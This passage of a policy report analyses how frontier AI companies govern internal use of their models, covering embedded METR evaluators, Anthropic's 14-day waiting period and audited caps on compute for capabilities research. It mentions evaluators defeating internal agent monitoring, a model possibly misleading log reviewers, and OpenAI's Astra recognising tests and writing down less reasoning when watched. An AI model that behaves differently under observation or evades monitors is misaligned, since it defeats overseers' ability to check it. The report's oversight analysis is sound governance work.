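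Companies have partly adopted the recommendation on scheming. Google DeepMind's lowest threshold, for evading oversight, addresses much the same danger, and a model that reaches it needs approval before high-risk internal use. But Google decides which uses are high-risk, and other uses can begin without approval. OpenAI's safety case requirement comes closer to the recommendation because it covers all agentic research jobs, not only high-risk ones. A safety case can still be wrong. In September, OpenAI's assumed that a model could not reach the internet. When outside reviewers examined a safety case on scheming that Google DeepMind had published, they raised new concerns that materially affected its scope and its usefulness for decisions.

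Access tiers exist, but they are cruder than Stix and colleagues wanted. OpenAI widens access as a model moves from research to staff use and then to customers, and Meta could restrict a dangerous model to a small group under its 2025 framework. Both companies base access mainly on the model's stage or danger, and less on what each employee needs. Applying the tiers to agents would probably be more useful, since an employee with permission to use a model can start many copies, each with the employee's access.

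The proposal for two oversight bodies is the one these frameworks reflect least. Google's unnamed governance function may serve some of the same purposes, but outsiders can't tell who sits on it or whether it has ever refused a deployment. Companies have done more to give outside evaluators access, which only loosely resembles the recommendation.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify that the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. OpenAI made a similar commitment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the White House Accord on Super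 Intelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry.

Negotiations over what evaluators could publish were difficult. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In mid-October Anthropic announced terms with METR that were more generous than those talks had suggested. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

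Anthropic had already given METR access on other terms. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in the statement printed by ETV Bharat that the measurement of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published in November, came from a separate project that began well before the embedded evaluators arrived. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had even less access for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

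| METR's work | What the evaluators could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment | Only the internal version of the report | Could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research speed | Non-public data, including scores of unreleased models, and interviews with researchers | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether findings depended on what it cut |
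| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, with the exceptions above | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public |

Outside evaluators are becoming more independent, though so far less in practice than on paper. In the deepest assessment, which covered research speed, METR lost most of its best evidence to redactions. Anthropic now has a narrower right to redact the embedded team's work, but there has been little chance yet to see how it applies that right. Mowshowitz argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is providing the full employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

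How much the exclusions matter depends on what the evaluators want to check. A model's architecture helps determine how many copies a chip can run, so without it METR would find it harder to calculate the company's maximum capacity. To find out how many agents ran last week, who started them and what they could access, evaluators need usage logs and permission records instead. Anthropic's announced exclusions don't cover these records, except where they contain customer data or legally privileged material.

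Other evaluators have less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. In October, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was in the lowest tier and was reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was also at an early stage. Johnson later wrote that all three organizations had employee-like access, but under the October terms only METR did.

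Six evaluators are also very few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, contrasts them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. At OpenAI's August rate, a research staff of 2,000 would generate about 50,000 agent-hours every working day, or more than 8,000 for each of six evaluators. The evaluators could only sample the logs or have AI models read them, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, though a model might mislead them about copies of itself.

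Small teams can find serious problems when they have a narrow target. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, according to METR's list of its work, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on the same kind of test at OpenAI, with a similar result. Testing the monitoring may be a better use of scarce evaluators than reading transcripts, because a flaw in the monitoring affects every copy the company runs.

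### Rules a company can rewrite

One objection to these frameworks is that each company writes its own, decides whether it has complied, and can change the text when compliance becomes burdensome. Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the best evidence for this objection. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. The new version commits Anthropic only to match competitors' safety efforts. Google's framework includes a milder version of the same reasoning, warning that some protections will reduce risk for society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

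Competition puts particular pressure on rules about internal use. A company that delays a release loses sales for a time. If it also keeps the model from its own researchers, it may develop the next model more slowly, and its rivals' advantage could grow. A promise that lapses when rivals move faster is therefore likely to lapse when running many internal copies would be most valuable.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the related problem that outsiders can't verify a pause when only the company knows the original schedule. The post is about Anthropic's delayed training run, but the postponed internal deployment is even harder to check because Anthropic hasn't identified the model. The post does acknowledge one outside check, which is that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a training delay, so the author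 believes that Anthropic did reschedule something.

California's SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own frameworks and requires them to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. That would make it difficult to weaken a framework quietly, though a developer could still do so openly. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mowshowitz describes the first as a submission for the law and the second as "for real". A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable under SB 53.

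Outside evaluators answer part of the objection, because they can contradict the company in public. In May 2026, METR, which had access to non-public material, published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low (METR, 2026). But METR could not require Anthropic to restrict the model while Anthropic produced a better argument.

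Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents inside four companies, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. A commenter on the report pointed to a footnote in which METR acknowledged that a company could have withdrawn silently at any time, and that METR had challenged redactions only in fairly serious cases. These concessions were reasonable in a first attempt, but they would be a poor basis for enforcing a limit that a company wanted to escape.

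The objection is therefore right that a company can set and relax its own limits, but it goes too far if it implies that published commitments are worthless. Frontier companies have given outsiders evidence that embarrassed the companies, and outsiders have found faults in their controls. An embedded evaluator could also verify a specific limit on internal use fairly easily, by comparing usage logs with a stated maximum of agent-hours or a list of teams allowed to run the model. Anthropic has not published such a maximum or list for its postponed deployment.

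## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model does research

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using the model for capabilities research. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. He also wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The same day, Anthropic said it had postponed an internal deployment, but it did not say for how long.

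### The promise and the proposed law

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Amodei, who describes recursive self-improvement as a wide range of activities. At the mundane end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the extreme end, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, without people intervening in or understanding the process. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be reckless to let it.

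The law therefore has to draw a line between filtering data and building a successor. Sorting research tasks into permitted and forbidden would be difficult, and someone would have to update the list as the work changed. A waiting period avoids some of that difficulty because it eventually permits all the tasks. Under Amodei's proposal, a "qualified agency" could extend the initial 60 to 90 days substantially. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal has no bill text or sponsor yet.

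The proposed law also seems to cover more than Anthropic's promise. Anthropic promises not to use a new model for research aimed at improving future models. The law would forbid anyone to use the model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", which seems to include work that isn't research, such as generating training data. It might also stop a rival from using the model for this purpose.

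The law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the waiting period by improving its models in small steps. If the law counted a 10% gain on some index as significant, five successive gains of 9% would raise the score by 54% without triggering a wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period, rather than the model just before it.

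Both versions also need a clear starting date, because post-training can continue for months after the initial training run. If the 14 days began when the initial run ended, they could pass while the model was still in post-training and nobody wanted to use it for research. If they began after the last round of post-training, the company could use an almost finished version for research before the waiting period started. Anthropic's phrase "after training each model" could refer to either date.

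### Control rods and delayed neutrons

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that companies must slow capability growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The waiting period applies that argument to the loop in which AI improves AI. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) illustrates the idea with a picture of Amodei lowering control rods into such a loop, as if it were a nuclear reactor.

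Recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one, could grow like a nuclear chain reaction. A chain reaction grows when each fission causes more than one new fission on average, and control rods lower that average by absorbing the neutrons that split further atoms. Amodei wants the wait to prevent recursive self-improvement "from accelerating out of control".

The comparison is generous to the waiting period, because a chain reaction's growth depends on two quantities:

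growth after time t = k^(t ÷ τ)

In a nuclear reactor, k is the number of new fissions that each fission causes, and τ is the time from one generation of fissions to the next. Control rods lower k, and the reaction dies out if k falls below 1. A waiting period lengthens the time between generations of models, which corresponds to τ, but doesn't change k. If each model is still better than the last, capabilities keep growing however long the wait, but more slowly.

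Delayed neutrons are a closer comparison. In an ordinary uranium reactor, fewer than 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds or longer after the fission that produced them, but this small share slows the reaction's growth enough for operators to adjust the control rods in time. The delay only helps if the operators make that adjustment. Similarly, a waiting period gives people time to test a model, but someone must still be able to restrict the model if the tests go badly.

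### How much a wait would slow research

Suppose that each generation of models takes 120 days to develop and depends on help from the previous generation, and that all progress stops during the wait. A 14-day wait would then add about 12% to each generation's development time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would add 50% to 75%. The table shows the same calculation for shorter development times.

| Generation without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
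|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (+12%) | 180 days (+50%) | 210 days (+75%) |
| 60 days | 74 days (+23%) | 120 days (+100%) | 150 days (+150%) |
| 30 days | 44 days (+47%) | 90 days (+200%) | 120 days (+300%) |

A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up, so "speed limit" is a reasonable name for it. Even if AI could do all the research for a new generation in an afternoon, a 14-day wait would limit a developer to 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to six, and a 90-day wait to four.

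In practice progress would not stop during the wait, because employees would carry on working with older models. If s is the speed of research without the new model, as a fraction of its speed with the new model, then:

days lost = length of the wait × (1 − s)

METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest a rough lower bound for s. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would still progress at 1.2, or 60% of its present pace. The waiting period takes away only the newest model, so s should be higher than 0.6.

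Even at 0.6, a 14-day wait would lengthen a 120-day generation by 5.6 days, or less than 5%. A 60-day wait would lengthen it by 20% and a 90-day wait by 30%. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the 14-day wait would add less than 3.5 days.

A company could reduce the loss further by using the wait to run experiments that older models had already designed, or a long training job that would have occupied its chips anyway. It would also spend some of those days testing the new model whether or not it had promised to. Anthropic has already postponed one model's full internal deployment for other reasons, and for a model like that the 14-day wait might add no delay.

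The loss would be much larger after a big jump in capability. If a new model made research ten times as fast as its predecessor did, s would fall to 0.1, and the developer would lose 12.6 days to a 14-day wait. The wait therefore has the most effect on sudden jumps, the cases that worry people most, and little effect on routine upgrades.

### Any number of copies from day 15

Anthropic's rule and the proposed law both set a waiting period without limiting the number of copies. Before day 15, Anthropic may run any number of copies on safety and security work. From day 15, it may also run as many on capabilities research as its chips can support.

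A developer could make up for a waiting period by running more copies afterwards. Suppose a company had planned to use 100,000 copies for capabilities research throughout a 120-day generation, which comes to 12 million copy-days. If the new model had to wait 14 days, about 113,000 copies could do the same amount of work in the remaining 106 days. After a 60-day wait the company would need 200,000 copies, and after a 90-day wait 400,000.

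Extra copies would not help with experiments that have to run in sequence, and the company would need enough chips for them. But finding 13% more capacity would be easy for a company that also serves customers, since it could slow their service slightly. Making up for a 90-day wait would be much harder. The longer wait therefore limits copies indirectly, through the supply of chips, in a way that the 14-day wait hardly does. (A cap on the share of computing power spent on capabilities research would work differently, because it would apply throughout the generation.)

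The wait also ends on a set date, whatever the tests have found. Anthropic could choose to hold the model back for longer, but the 14-day rule doesn't require it to. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice if that became true.

The wait also would not necessarily give outsiders time to react. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If the new rule had been in force and the wait had begun when that internal use did, the wait would have ended at least four weeks before the announcement.

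### Delaying internal use, release or both

A stricter rule could temporarily forbid all internal use of a new model except testing. The main argument is that a model gains much of its authority when it passes from research to staff use, as at OpenAI. A model with hidden flaws could misuse that authority while supposedly only helping with security or fixing bugs. The stricter rule would also be easier to check than Anthropic's, because any job outside the test environment would break it, whatever its purpose.

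During the waiting period, Anthropic loses the useful work the new model could have done. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its models found many of them. If the newest model were the best at finding such issues, blocking its internal use would leave the company easier to attack during the wait.

A block on internal use would also not have covered OpenAI's incidents in July and September, because it exempts testing. It would make sense only alongside sandboxes that can contain the model, and perhaps only after those are in place, since forbidding staff to use a model achieves little if the company can't keep it isolated during testing.

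If a rule delayed internal use but allowed an immediate release, customers, including rival AI companies, could use the model for their own research before its developer could. Delaying all use would prevent that, but it would also delay access for people who wanted the model for medicine or for defending their networks.

A delay that applied only to release would not slow the developer's own research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes such delays from true pacing for this reason, and notes that American regulation seems to be heading towards them. A release delay alone could make the problem of internal copies worse, because it lengthens the time during which only the developer has the model. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held Mythos back from customers from February to June 2026, about eight times as long as the wait it now imposes on its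 own capabilities research.

### A freeze above a capability level

Under a freeze, a company whose model passed a set capability level could not train it further or use it until adequate safeguards were in place, however long that took. Amodei's proposed law includes such thresholds alongside the waiting period.

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, favour a milder version. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, proposes that the government decide in advance at what point automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. The government would then give any company that passed that point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh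 the harm, particularly if governments wrote the rules badly. They recommend preparing the thresholds now because a government could not carry out the policy at short notice.

Any freeze relies on tests that can show when a model has become dangerous. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators have no reliable way to tell. They say approving models case by case could amount to "safety-washing", with companies continuing dangerous work with official approval, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026).

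The case of OpenAI's Astra supports their doubts. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Bad tests do less harm under a waiting period, because it applies to every new frontier model, including those that look safe. Someone still has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, but comparing its capability with its predecessor's is easier than measuring whether it is dangerous. Bad tests would matter again when the agency decides whether to extend the wait, since it would presumably base that decision on the same tests.

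### Checking compliance

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company keeps to the 14-day wait. Amodei's essay doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping or publishing a log of which jobs use a new model. Amodei partly agrees with the objection. He argues for a law because "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could check much of Anthropic's compliance with the rule. They would need to know when training ended, which jobs used the model in the following two weeks, and what those jobs were for. Anthropic's systems should already record the first two. An evaluator could start with the jobs that used the most inference compute, since a few stray requests would hardly speed up development of the next model. As far as is known, nobody has asked METR to do this, so for now the public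 must rely on Anthropic's own account.

The purpose of a job is harder to establish, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Some research serves both safety and capabilities. For example, Anthropic asked its team of Claude agents to find a better way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Such a method would help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but it could also improve the next commercial model. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following, according to Parekh. They will presumably return to capabilities research at some point and bring whatever they have learned from the new model.

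Ending the exemption would be a poor remedy because safety researchers would have to study the newest model using only older ones, at the time when they most needed to understand it. A narrower rule could keep the exemption but require teams to register each exempt project with the evaluators before it started, and forbid the company to use the results in training its next model until the wait was over. Researchers would still remember what they had learned, but both measures would make it harder to relabel a capabilities project as safety work.

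### Whether 14 days is too short

Häggström's main complaint is that the wait is too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone that point by 84 days. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the details, he revised the slower speed to 85 km/h.

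Häggström's new figure is about right for Anthropic's own rule. If research during the wait runs at 0.6 of its normal speed (s = 0.6) and a generation lasts 120 days, a 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 km/h to about 86. The proposed 90-day wait would slow the car to about 69, or to 51 if research stopped completely during the wait. Häggström wants the car to stop, so none of these speeds would satisfy him. He also assumes six generations, which he calls optimistic, and the real number could be smaller or larger.

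In Anthropic's defence, it could lose its competitive position if it waited longer. Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rodriguez adds that a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its competitors do.

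There is also a less drastic reason to doubt the competitive argument. By the estimate above, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back by at most 24 days of progress per generation. Anthropic had just postponed a training run by at least 42 days, with no promise that anyone else would do the same. The comparison is imperfect because the postponement happened once and research continued during it, while the wait would recur with every new frontier model. Still, it suggests that Anthropic could accept a wait longer than 14 days, at least for models that looked unusually capable.

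Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks even 60 to 90 days is too short. He told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The wait alone wouldn't, because a 90-day wait limits a company to about four generations a year but doesn't limit how much better each one is. If every generation brought twice the improvement of the one before, progress would keep accelerating even at four generations a year.

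The proposal would let the agency respond to such a trend by lengthening the wait. To do this well, the agency would have to measure the improvement and reach a decision before the wait ran out. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring progress there, which is longer than the 60-day wait. An agency that worked at the same speed would have to extend the wait before it had finished measuring.

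## A cap on the share of computing power spent on capabilities research

Under a compute share cap, a company may spend only a set percentage of its computing power on making AI more capable, but it can use its newest model for that research from the first day. A waiting period delays that use without limiting how much computing power the company then spends on the research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* is a detailed plan for such a cap, published in November 2026 by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast. Under the plan, AI companies would publish how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. They would then shift much of that power from capabilities research to serving customers and to safety work. Dean and Larsen published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any one detail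 of it.

### Logs, labels and published shares

A company would start by recording every job its chips run, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). Each entry would give the person or account behind the job, the type of chip and the time. For inference, the entry would also give the model and the number of tokens. For a research job, it would also identify the code and data, the agent that launched the job, and any agents the job launched. An auditor could then trace an experiment back to the agent that started it and find everything else that agent launched.

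Next, the company converts the computing power of its various chips into a single unit, such as the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, and sorts the jobs. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest. Dean and Larsen define capabilities work broadly, as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training better models, and running copies of a model to support any of these. They admit there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't make large gains in capability through permitted work.

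Dean and Larsen's definition is stricter than Anthropic's 14-day rule, which lets Anthropic decide what counts as safety work. Under their definition, the Claude agents' project on supervising stronger models would probably use up part of the capabilities allowance.

The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an example company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research.

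| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customers' use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Filters that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, capabilities research loses 70% of its computing power, and most of that share goes to customers. A company under such a cap could therefore earn more from its chips in the short run, which makes the plan easier to accept than an order to switch them off. The cap could also be set at a level other than 19%. Larsen and Dean (2026) use a 15% cap starting in January 2027 to estimate how much time a cap would gain, in a version of the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog.

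Alongside the shares, the company would publish its method, its conversion rates between chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computing power they use. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosure in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and that the disclosure later move to financial reports or a dedicated law with heavier penalties. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly deter a company that wanted to mislead the public about its research.

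Executives could still lie, and staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge. But Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive who had to sign such a report would want to be sure it was true and would have people inside the company check it.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs this kind of audited account, even a limit that doesn't mention computing power. Lifland gives the example of a delay to internal deployment, which a company could follow on the chips that an auditor watches and ignore on others. METR's evaluators would face this problem if they tried to check Anthropic's 14-day wait. They could examine the jobs in Anthropic's logs, but they would also have to know that the logs covered every cluster.

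### How many copies fit under a cap

Dean and Larsen's plan has no separate limit on copies. It classifies a company's coding agents as internal inference, along with evaluations and the sessions in which a model practises tasks during training, and divides all internal inference into capabilities and safety work. Agents doing capabilities research therefore count toward the same cap as experiments and training runs. Agents that search the company's systems for security flaws don't count toward it, so a company could run as many of those as it had chips for.

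The fleet of 100,000 chips from the start of this report shows the effect of a cap. Each chip produces 1,000 tokens per second and each agent uses 50, so one chip runs 20 agents. Suppose a third of the chips used for capabilities research run agents and the rest are used for experiments and training. If capabilities research gets 64% of the fleet, about 21,300 chips run about 427,000 copies. If it gets 15%, 5,000 chips run 100,000 copies. The table changes one condition at a time.

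| Case | Chips running research agents | Copies doing capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, 64% share | about 21,300 | about 427,000 |
| 19% share | about 6,300 | about 127,000 |
| 15% cap | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| 15% cap, software doubles each chip's output | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 15% cap, agents run at a fifth of the speed | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 15% cap, whole allowance goes to agents | 15,000 | 300,000 |
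| 15% cap, fleet four times as large | 20,000 | 400,000 |

Doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies because the cap applies to chips, not the tokens they produce. Epoch AI's figure of a nearly 1.8-fold gain in a year suggests that doubling is realistic. A company that doubled its efficiency and quadrupled its number of chips would have 800,000 copies on capabilities research without breaking the rule, nearly twice as many as before the cap.

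The published shares would not show any of this, because a single figure for capabilities research combines agents, experiments and training. An auditor could instead use the log to add up the tokens from internal inference and work out the average number of copies from the total. For example, 100,000 agents each producing 50 tokens per second would generate about 6 trillion tokens in two weeks. The auditor would not have to decide whether a short-lived helper or a waiting session counts as a copy, because each adds to the total only when it produces tokens.

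The cap would slow research more than a limit on copies alone, because it also reduces the chips available for experiments. Under the equation that Tadepalli borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt, with agents as the only labour, cutting the number of agents from 427,000 to 100,000 while keeping the same chips for experiments makes software progress 2.2 times slower. Cutting both in the same proportion, as the 15% cap does, makes it 4.3 times slower. A company could reduce the slowdown by dividing its smaller allowance differently, but running more agents would mean running fewer experiments.

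### Research outside the count

Dean and Larsen think basic logging and sorting would not be enough to verify a real slowdown, since a company that was losing ground would have strong reasons to cheat. They list seven ways it could. In their diagram, five occur when the company logs its jobs, since it could leave out chips or record false details. They worry most about the other two, external computing power and mislabelled research, partly because either can happen without anyone telling an outright lie.

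Capabilities research doesn't count towards the cap when another company does it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forerunner of the plan from August 2026, describes how an outside firm could buy access to the model as an ordinary customer, have it generate training data or practise tasks, grade the results and send the best ones back to the developer. The developer would record all of that computing power as serving a customer. It could also train on its records of what real customers did.

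Even a small amount of research counted as customer use could put a developer over the cap. If customers use half of a company's chips, and a tenth of that use is really research for the developer, a company that appears to be at the 15% cap is actually using 20% of its computing power for capabilities research. The logs may not reveal this, because companies promise some customers not to keep their prompts and answers. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data. That is easier to check, since an auditor can look at what goes into a training run without knowing what every customer was doing.

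A team inside the company that wants more chips than the allowance permits can describe its project as safety research, and often the description will be partly true. The random sample of 30 projects is meant to catch this. If disguised capabilities research takes up 10% of the non-capabilities computing power, the chance that at least one of the 30 draws includes it is 96%. If it takes up 2%, the chance is only 45% in one report, but a year of fortnightly reports with fresh samples would almost certainly include it. The check is weakest after a disguised project has been drawn, because the company writes the description and someone outside has to recognise the project as capabilities research.

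The August proposal was designed to avoid the labelling problem. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on "transparent" safety research, whose code and results they would have to publish. A company could still do capabilities research on the transparent share, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the results for free. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work.

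Publication could make safety research less useful, though, because researchers might avoid testing the company's real production code if the tests would reveal it. The AI Futures Project proposed starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and letting researchers ask an auditor for permission to withhold particular details. Sorting projects by purpose, as the November plan does, lets safety teams keep their work private but brings back disputes over how to label projects.

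With stronger auditing, Dean and Larsen believe they could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade the rule. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reported 15% could be using 21% for capabilities research, and the illustrative fleet would have 140,000 research agents instead of 100,000. If it means 6% of the capabilities share, the true share would be under 16%. Even with the larger error, the share would fall from 64% to 21%, so the cap would still achieve most of its purpose.

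Technical checks could eventually reduce reliance on a company's own records. The August proposal mentions hardware features that certify which software a chip is running, and mathematical proofs that confirm a job was what the company claimed without revealing its contents. A company would find these hard to defeat unless it physically tampered with its own data centres, which the AI Futures Project thinks unlikely. The project considers government-backed auditors with deep access good enough for rules within one country.

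### How much slower progress would be

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI does most AI research. They assume that the cap starts within weeks of the proposal and that companies comply with it. They think a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments would have to use the time to put something more durable in place.

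The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding (Automated Coder) and superintelligence. A modified version of the model estimates that if a company lost nine-tenths of its research computing power, progress would be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The calculation cuts the computing power used for experiments, research agents and final training runs by the same proportion. It then compares how long a company takes to get from one milestone to the next with and without the cut. In both cases, it assumes the company gets no more chips or staff after the first milestone.

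A tenfold cut doesn't take away what the company already has. It keeps its best model, and can go on training it and using it for research. But it can't apply a new algorithm to computing power it has already spent. Each improvement only makes later training more productive, and after the cut there is a tenth as much of that training. At first, therefore, progress falls to a tenth of its earlier rate. It recovers somewhat as better software makes up for part of the missing hardware. Solving the model's equations for the rate it settles at gives:

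slowdown = 10^((e + d) ÷ (1 + d))

Here e measures how strongly research effort depends on computing power, and d measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If e is 0.6, a tenfold cut in computing power reduces research effort about fourfold. If improvements never get harder to find (d = 0), progress is also about four times slower. With d at 1 it is 6.3 times slower, and as d rises further the slowdown approaches tenfold. The slowdown grows with d because a company with less hardware needs better software to reach the same milestone, and it has to find the extra improvements after it has used up the easy ones.

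Neither d nor e is well known. The estimate of e comes from asking AI researchers, and d depends on the current pace of software progress, which is the largest source of uncertainty. The timing of the cut matters a little. If it came two years before Automated Coder, the median slowdown would be about fivefold. The model treats all training as one continuous run, but a company sometimes has to restart training from scratch to use a new design. That would take much longer on a tenth of the hardware, so the real slowdown may be larger than the model's estimate.

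The 15% cap is a smaller cut, reducing the share of computing power spent on capabilities research from 64% to 15%. If the same relationship holds and the company adds no chips, progress would be about three times slower, with a range from 2.2 to 3.7. Work that would have taken eighteen months would then take four and a half years. Real fleets grow quickly, though, and under a percentage cap the computing power allowed for capabilities research grows with them.

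Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, consider what happens when the supply of computing power keeps growing, but more slowly. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while computing power for research and training also grew at a steady rate. In their model, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. The steady growth of both then leads to a simple rule:

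future growth of time horizon = future growth of compute × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of compute)

If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models in each family had nearly the same training methods but different amounts of training compute. They found roughly the same straight-line relationship (on logarithmic scales) in both families. The line flattened slightly among the largest models, and they don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

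They then applied the rule to OpenAI's forecast of its own spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. In the resulting projection, AI can do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend predicts. Those dates already look too late, because METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as the trend used in the projection.

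The weak point may be the assumption that computing power, not labour, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly for simplicity and acknowledge that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. If AI labour now contributes much of the progress, as METR guesses it does at Anthropic, their rule would underestimate what a company could do with fixed hardware. A cap that also reduces the number of agents would partly address this problem, but not if each new generation of agents is much better than the last.

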